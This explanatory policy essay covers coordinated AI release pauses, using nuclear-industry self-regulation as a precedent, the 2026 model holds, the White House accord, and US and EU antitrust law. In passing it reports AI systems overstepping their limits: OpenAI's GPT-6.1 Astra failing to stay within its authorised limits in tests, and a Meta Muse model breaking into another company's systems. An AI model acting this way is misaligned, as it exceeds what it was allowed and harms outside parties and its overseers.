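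US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. It grades the plants, and in its early decades the utilities' chief executives heard one another's grades at a yearly meeting. The industry's mutual insurer charged more for plants with poor grades. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules in those years, so INPO was not responsible for the whole drop.

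*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), shows why INPO needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure worked much better once everyone had seen that the commission would close a plant.

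INPO covered every operator, had outsiders inspect them, and was backed by a regulator. Responsible Care had none of these advantages in the years King and Lenox studied. In INPO's early years, most US utilities also sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so one could lend engineers to another without helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers, so an AI equivalent of INPO would need inspectors who don't work for a rival, and its members would have more to gain from ignoring it.

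### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and unilaterally withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is harmless by present standards, so the episode matters only for how others responded.

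Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had rebuilt the full model and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI's staff and others, he changed his mind, partly because he did not want to weaken the habit of thinking before a release. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same.

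OpenAI withheld the full model for almost nine months, but a copy was public after six. Leahy, a small outsider, had been persuaded to follow the norm, but another small outsider released the copy, which ended the delay early. To prevent this, the same persuasion would have had to work on everyone with $50,000 and the necessary skill.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Later commitments allowed for this problem by releasing a company from its promise if others did not hold back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will train and release models, originally included a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The February 2026 version dropped that promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reasoning that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers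 with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic ended its commitment to withhold a potentially unsafe model even if someone else had released one first. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz concludes that the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". He thinks the old promises did some good because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter.

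OpenAI's clause is narrower. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but the company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

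Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers use them. It warns that Google DeepMind's own adoption of these safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind could therefore invoke this condition if a rival had not adopted similar safeguards, even if the rival had released nothing dangerous.

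Suppose two developers, A and B, each promise to withhold a dangerous model unless the other releases one. If both expect restraint, both hold back, and neither has to trust the other for long, since each can respond at once if the other releases. But if either believes a false rumour that the other is about to release, both may release their models. And if another developer, D, publishes its weights, A and B are both free to release even though neither has broken its promise.

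OpenAI's conditions would limit the damage in the last case. Users can remove the safeguards from D's model, so almost any protection A used would be stronger, but A would still have to show that its own release added little risk. If D's model could break into 50 of 100 test networks and A's could break into 60, that argument might succeed, but it should fail if A's could break into 90. The weakness of all three clauses is that the company that wants to release decides whether the conditions apply.

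Anthropic has also made a slowdown promise that takes effect only if others join. Tech Trenches says the company's first slowdown pledge, from the summer of 2026, "never has to be kept", since some rival will always refuse. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic's proposed pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together under effective verification. Such a promise protects Anthropic from pausing alone, but it also lets any one large laboratory block the pause.

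### Models that companies held back in 2026

Several companies held models back in 2026 without a promise that their rivals would do the same. The longest delay with known dates was for Anthropic's Mythos models, which are strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic had the first of these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them.

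Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was at most eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and four months after it sold one. The four months of waiting seem to have given defenders a head start over users of GLM-5.3. However, according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April.

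Meta also delayed its Muse model. In a post of 15 September, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had put off the release "for several months to focus on safety and security" and had not asked others to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He presented this as ordinary good practice. His statement is the only evidence for the length of the delay and the reason for it, and companies delay products for many reasons.

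OpenAI's hold came two weeks later. On 28 September news broke that it had stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, which reduced the revenue it would lose by waiting.

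On 30 November, Anthropic announced both a training delay and a hold on releases, the second of which is closer to a release pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, confirms that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Accounts differ on how much the hold covers. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says Anthropic put off the general release of "some of their frontier models" until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also refers to some launches. The hold probably covers only some models, and it came too late to cover Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November.

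Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay before the announcement, in the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October, which put the delay at more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights and its intellectual property from theft, and that it warned investors such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

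Outsiders can do little to check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The blog still accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has also described how it is using the time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others. Business Today adds that the company had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

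Holding back new models could be expensive for Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. At the same share, the hypothetical developer A, which earns about $3.3 billion a month, would get about $2.7 billion of that from such models. After six months without a release, all of A's models would be at least six months old, and A would have to keep those customers with them.

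Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it to its global indexes.

The gap between what Anthropic does and what it wants the law to require is a better guide to what a company loses by acting alone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Part of the gap may be caution about an untested rule, since he calls the 14 days an experiment. But the gap also fits the company's message to investors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will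 not pace the frontier by itself, and that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

### What rivals released meanwhile

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out about three weeks after Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the training delay. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Coding is also one of Anthropic's main markets, so Google was competing for the customers Anthropic most needed to keep.

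Anthropic was slow to stop releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and released its November models ten days before the stock market listing. The companies' holds therefore only partly overlapped. While OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in October and early November, Google and Anthropic released stronger models.

Smaller developers were gaining customers too. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. The same article cites figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, where open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Most of this growth came before the autumn holds and probably reflects low prices. But it means customers who lose patience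 with a paused developer can switch to an open model, and many have already tried one.

These releases don't prove that the holds failed, because OpenAI and Anthropic each acted on a fault or weakness in their own models, and a rival with better safeguards would have had no reason to stop. However, the holds had little visible effect as attempts to start a wider pause. OpenAI published its call for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay, but as Tech Trenches notes, that statement contained no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

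### Setting an example or acting alone

Amodei expects good practice to spread through a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a precaution is possible and recruits, customers and journalists then press its rivals to copy it. He does not use the phrase to mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

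Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of a race to the top. Within three weeks of Anthropic's commitment in September, Altman had promised to match it and the White House had drawn up an accord that includes outside evaluators. But embedding evaluators hurts a company's business much less than withholding a product does. A six-month pause may attract recruits, but customers may leave for a stronger model. The race to the top works less well for a long release pause than for precautions that a company can adopt without falling behind.

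Amodei also acknowledges that the leader has the most influence over others but speeds up the field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which does more harm than good if even the best safety practice is inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes. Being in the lead matters more for a release pause, though, because a follower that withholds a weaker model delays nothing.

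Zuckerberg thinks developers need neither a leader to copy nor an agreement. Every lab, he wrote, has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a pace that lets it train its models safely. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reports his two main reasons. The first is that a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, because people won't want agents that disobey them. The second is that companies face liability when their systems cause harm. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, takes a similar view. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he regards safety as an engineering problem and expects market pressure to hold companies accountable.

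This argument is strongest when the fault harms the customer. Customers don't want to pay for an agent that deletes their files, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits Zuckerberg's account quite well. The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the model has done what he asked, and he has no complaint as a customer. Liability could make up for this only if the victim can trace the attack to the model and convince a court that the developer was at fault, and the developer has enough money to pay. If the hypothetical developer C, with revenue of $100 million a year, contributed to an attack that cost $5 billion, others would bear most of that loss even if C went bankrupt.

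Meta's own record also shows the limits of relying on each company's care, since a company can spend months on safety and still harm an outsider by accident. In August, Meta disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration in the test, which was run by the outside firm Irregular, so the incident does not show that the model was unsafe to sell.

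Zuckerberg had a second reason to oppose a coordinated slowdown. In an early August essay quoted in Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he warned that any policy that slowed the release of American models by even a month could seriously weaken US leadership and let foreign models pull ahead. This seems inconsistent with Meta's willingness to delay Muse for several months. The two positions are compatible if one company's delay hardly matters while its American rivals keep releasing models, but then Meta's delay is weak evidence that all of them could be trusted to wait when it mattered.

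Both men welcome independent evaluators, and both have held back models unilaterally. They differ on what happens when waiting becomes expensive. Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and UA.News quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. His reasoning is more convincing for a release pause, because a company could earn the most by ending the pause in the months when it matters most.

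### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, follows Zuckerberg's approach more closely than Amodei's. Its starting principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. The accord asks each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that these controls work,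 and a board committee makes sure the company acts on their findings.

The companies are to meet regularly to set standards, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord has no common auditor or single method of testing. A company could therefore meet every requirement with an auditor it chose itself and tests no rival used, the weakness that led Alaga and Schuett to prefer a single shared auditor.

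| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Members of one trade association | Every US nuclear utility | Six companies |
| Who checks | Each member | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | An auditor hired by each company |
| Who learns the results | The association | Other utilities' chief executives | A committee of the company's board |
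| What a failure costs | No explicit penalty | Higher insurance costs, pressure from peers, and possible closure by the regulator | No explicit penalty |

The accord improves on the early Responsible Care programme by using outside auditors, but it lacks the features that made INPO effective. Five of its six signatories compete mainly as developers of frontier models, while the sixth, Nvidia, is mainly a chip business. No Chinese developer signed. Of the hypothetical developers, A and B might sign such an accord, while C and D could stay out without penalty.

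A coordinated pause could still make use of the accord. If each auditor reported a failed test to the other signatories as well as to the company's board, the signatories would have the notice they need to coordinate a pause. They would still have to agree on which result counts as a failure and promise to withhold similar models. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops.

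OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also exploring a joint standards body in September, according to Hindustan Times. Such a body could choose a shared auditor and a common danger threshold, and would resemble INPO more closely than the accord does. It would still need a way to deal with a member that failed the test and released its model anyway.

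## Agreements between competing developers and antitrust law

If developers signed a contract to pause, they could sue for damages when a member releases a dangerous model anyway. But a promise between competitors to hold back products may be illegal under antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing to restrict competition.

### The terms of a pause contract

Suppose the invented developers A and B want to bind themselves to three-month pauses. Their contract needs at least these terms:

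- Promise: during a pause, each signatory withholds any model that succeeds in 20 or more of 100 simulated attacks.
- Trigger: a pause begins when a shared auditor finds that a signatory's model has succeeded at least 50 times in 100.
- Notice: the auditor tells every signatory that a pause has begun, but passes on no release plans or other business secrets.
- Payment for a breach: a signatory that releases early pays damages or loses a deposit.
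- Exit: a signatory can leave on 90 days' notice, though not during a pause. All of them may release if the auditor confirms that an outsider has released an equally capable model.
- Minimum participation: the contract binds nobody until both A and B have signed.

The notice period has to be longer than B's two-month lag. Otherwise B could give notice when it saw a dangerous model coming and be free to release by the time it had finished the model.

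Damages are slow to collect, because A would have to prove in court how much business it lost. The contract could fix the sum in advance, but American courts enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not a penalty meant to deter a breach. If B's early release would take 10 per cent of A's business for a month, about $330 million would be a reasonable estimate, and paying it would also cancel B's gain. If a bank held a deposit of that size, A would not have to pursue B for the money. B earns more than that in a month, but the hypothetical developers C and D each earn less than that in a year, so they could hardly afford to sign on the same terms.

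Courts will not order a company to carry out an agreement that antitrust law forbids. B could therefore release early and argue that it owes nothing because the contract was illegal from the start.

### Binding nobody until enough have signed

The minimum participation clause protects B from pausing alone. Suppose A's model crosses the danger threshold on 1 January and B's crosses it in March. Each month that the first release of such a model is delayed is worth $30 million to B, because the delay lowers the risk of an accident. Withholding its own model in March costs B $50 million. If A does not pause, it releases in January, and B would bear that cost without delaying the first release.

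| Invented developer B's choice | If A signs | If A does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum, B signs | Both pause: B gains $40 million | B pauses alone: B loses $50 million |
| No minimum, B stays out | A pauses alone for two useful months: B gains $60 million | No pause: nothing |
| Both must sign, B signs | Both pause: B gains $40 million | No pause: nothing |
| Both must sign, B stays out | No pause: nothing | No pause: nothing |

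Without the minimum clause, B does better by staying out whether or not A signs, even before counting the customers it would win from A in March. With the clause, B cannot lose by signing, and it gains $40 million if A signs too.

The clause also lets B hold out for a better deal. If the pause is worth $200 million to A after subtracting A's lost sales, B can demand a share of that value before it signs, perhaps as cheap access to A's computers. More developers could do this with a nine-month pause, because it needs all four and any of them could block it, so D could demand far more than its own sales are worth.

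Russia was in this position with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by countries responsible for 55 per cent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36 per cent, pulled out, it could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Putin had publicly linked the two.

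Lowering the minimum number of signers weakens the power to hold out but brings back free riding. In the earlier example of ten equal developers, each one that pauses loses 2.5 and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 1, and only three pause without a contract. If the contract takes effect only if all ten sign, each gets 7.5 by signing and nothing by refusing, so all ten sign. If it takes effect with seven, one refusal no longer ends the pause. But the seven signers get 4.5 each while the three outsiders get 7 each, so every developer would rather be one of the outsiders.

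The signatories must also be willing to abandon the pause if any required developer refuses to sign. If one of the ten refused, the other nine could still get 6.5 each by pausing without it, so they would be tempted to write a new contract for nine. A developer that expects this will refuse to sign the original contract. It is therefore better to require signatures only from the developers without which the pause would fail. For a three-month pause, those are A and B, since D needs four months to catch up.

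### How US courts would judge a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and only where separate companies have agreed on something. If company A announces a pause and company B independently decides to do the same, they have no agreement. But a court can infer an agreement, even without a signed document, when one company proposes a plan and its rivals act on it, knowing that the plan needs all of them.

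After finding an agreement, a court decides how closely to examine it. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, condemning them without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Agreements to limit output usually fall into the per se group, and a pause looks like one. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a pause as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If A and B both wait until April, customers go without the better models that A would have released in January and B in March. Oil companies that agreed to shut their wells for three months would reduce supply in much the same way. A court might therefore never consider the developers' good intentions.

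Developers may be able to defend a pause under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose A and B run a joint laboratory that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and each agrees not to release a model until the laboratory has finished testing it. The wait helps the testing work, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If the laboratory finishes in two weeks and the companies wait three months, the defense is much weaker. Clubic, a French technology site, similarly says the defense weakens if the pause becomes the main part of the agreement.

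Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead accepts that a court might treat an AI pause more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

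A successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times its damages. Suppose 20 million people pay A and B $20 a month, and a court finds that a three-month pause made each subscription worth $1 a month less. Subscribers would have lost $60 million, so the developers would owe $180 million. Plaintiffs can collect the full amount from any one defendant. If C had signed too, it could in theory owe more than its annual revenue. A small developer therefore has a good reason to stay out of a pause, even if the larger ones think they can defend it.

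### Four arrangements compared

The risk depends heavily on what the developers agree to do.

| Arrangement | What invented developers A and B agree on | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral announcement | Nothing | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared safety standards | How to test and secure models, while each decides when to release | Fairly low, if the standards are open and objective |
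| Common auditor | Separate contracts with an auditor that can order a pause | Moderate, because A's failed test can stop B's sales |
| Agreed delay | Neither releases before a certain date or test result | High, because a court may see a bare cut in output |

Among the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, Felstead considers separate contracts with an auditor easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct agreement between developers, but not safe. If each developer signs only because it knows the others will, a court can treat the separate contracts as one agreement.

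The wording of an agreement also matters. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies' own statements had put them in a difficult position, and that they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

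A pause that follows such advice may be easy to defend but may not work. Felstead points out that commitment, notice, verification and consequences for leaving make a pause effective, but also prove that an agreement exists. A minimum participation clause is especially awkward for the defence because it is written evidence that each competitor will hold back only if the others do.

### The European carmakers' case

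European law is at least as strict. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements to limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A release pause limits the supply of products, and a halt to training limits technical development. The companies can claim an exception if their agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves real competition in the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $4 billion for the hypothetical developer A.

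In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler over cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The carmakers had technology that could clean exhaust better than the law required. They agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and on how far a car should travel between refills, and so avoided competing to exceed the legal minimum. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, without any price-fixing.

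The case is a warning to AI developers, but it is an imperfect comparison for a release pause because the carmakers held back a technology that would have protected the public, while a pause holds back one that might harm it. An agreement among AI companies not to use a safety measure would resemble the case much more closely. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, told Clubic that such an agreement could lead to charges in the United States too. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their work together raised no concern, including a standard filler neck for the fluid and joint software to control the dose. Common tests and shared security tools for AI models are more like that work than like the tank agreement.

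### The subscribers' lawsuit

The class action filed in California on 18 September 2026 is an early test of how these rules apply to AI. The four named plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow down and so made those subscriptions less valuable.

Most of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies mainly on Amodei's essay of 12 September and the other three companies' replies to it that day. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by AI employees as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint, but not to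 a company slowing down by itself.

The case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Neither Amodei nor the executives who backed him named a date, a capability or a model to withhold. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Anthropic and Google also kept releasing frontier models that autumn, which would be unusual if they had just agreed to slow down.

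The July statement is also weak evidence because its signatories asked for government help, and antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask for government action. According to ETV Bharat, the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules or antitrust exemptions.

The plaintiffs would also have to prove harm by showing which better models the companies would have released, when, and how much those models would have been worth to someone paying $20 a month. OpenAI's and Anthropic's later decisions to hold back releases might help the plaintiffs, but each company has given its own reasons.

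Private discussions could be more useful to the plaintiffs than the public posts. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Such talks are not illegal in themselves. If the plaintiffs obtain internal messages in discovery, they will look for any discussion of release dates.

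SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send its part to arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the subscribers opposed this on 27 October. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision did not settle whether the companies had an agreement with each other.

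The companies also face a lawsuit with the opposite aim. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, four nonprofit groups sued the same four companies and Meta in November under California's unfair competition law. The groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. If they won, a court order would require each company to stop, so the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

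### Ways to get legal protection

The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a specific proposal. The letter reduces the risk of a federal case, but the department can change its mind. A letter also does not prevent lawsuits by state attorneys general or by private plaintiffs such as the subscribers.

General guidance has the same weakness. An agency can explain how it reads the law, but only Congress can create a new exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a statement that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but notes that discussions of release timing and the pace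 of development are much closer to the legal limit.

Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said on 17 September that the government was considering an update to the 2014 guidance and that any frontier developer could have a meeting. According to Perfil, none had asked for one. The department published AI guidance on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a memo on how prosecutors will judge companies' internal controls, not on cooperation between competitors.

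The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives limited protection to joint research and production. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the government within 90 days of their agreement, a losing defendant pays actual rather than triple damages. A joint testing laboratory could qualify. However, the act generally excludes agreements about how members market or provide their own separate products, so it would give little protection to a promise by A and B to withhold their models. Congress extended the act to standards organisations in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight accordingly describes the protection as partial.

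A statutory exemption would be stronger because it could also stop private lawsuits. Earlier in 2026, senators sought a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies were still seeking an exemption in October, having approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

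The government could also require developers by statute to stop at a certain capability. Felstead writes that this would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a plan to support prices, even if federal officials had known and approved of it. The voluntary White House accord would therefore probably not protect its signatories if they agreed on a delay.

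Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers an option between a formal order and mere encouragement. It lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive plan would work. The government used the section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Section 708 might suit a pause that A and B had already accepted, but the government would have to be willing to sponsor it, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

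### Whether the companies need permission

Amodei and OpenAI have disagreed about how much antitrust protection developers need to cooperate on safety. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", or at least to make such talks possible. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety rules but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Lehane also told reporters that the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver, Business Today reports.

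OpenAI and Amodei differ less once the activities are separated. OpenAI is probably right about embedded evaluators, common tests and warnings about vulnerabilities. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, has said that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. None of this shows that competitors may agree on when to release their products, and Amodei's caution is better founded on that question.

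David Sacks sees the request for an exemption as a pretext for building a cartel, and has called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, according to Clubic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep competitors out.

A cartel profits by making its product scarce. Two companies that slowed down by themselves would struggle to do this, because customers could turn to Google, Meta or a Chinese developer. Ferguson's combination is more worrying because the law would also force everyone else to wait, so the leaders could hold back new models and spend less on development without losing customers. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only pauses that an outside auditor had triggered, required minutes of every meeting and expired after a few years. Felstead, who wants a narrow mechanism for safety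 agreements, also insists on conditions that would stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, has argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, because customers will have more to buy if the market survives. He avoids the mistake the engineers made in 1978, when they argued that competition was too dangerous.

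The hypothetical developers A and B together earn $45 billion a year. If a pause costs them $300 million in sales, a court could find that it increases their expected sales only if it believed the pause lowers the chance of a year-long shutdown of their business by more than 0.67 percentage points, since 0.67 per cent of $45 billion is about $300 million. That is a small change, but nobody can measure it reliably. Judges would have to choose between experts' guesses, and a company couldn't know in advance which one they would accept. Lawrence's argument is a good reason for Congress to permit some pauses, but companies would be taking a risk if they relied on it to agree to one without permission.

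### What signatories may do to a developer that refuses

A lawful agreement among competitors can become illegal when they use it against someone else. Competitors engage in a group boycott when they jointly refuse to deal with another company or persuade its suppliers to refuse. Courts often treat this as illegal per se if the boycotters dominate the market or control something the target needs to compete. Otherwise, they usually apply the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court did in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which concerned a shop that a buying cooperative had expelled.

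Safety is not an automatic defence here either. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a trade association had refused its gas burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies in the association would not supply gas for burners without one. It claimed the association's tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead.

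Members can also abuse the process of writing a standard. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit for buildings, so they recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against approval. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust exemption for petitioning the government did not protect them, even though many state and local governments adopted the association's code. If A and B wrote a safety test that open-weight models could never pass, D might make a similar complaint. A and B would have a better defence if independent experts had written the test, anyone could take it and D could appeal against the result.

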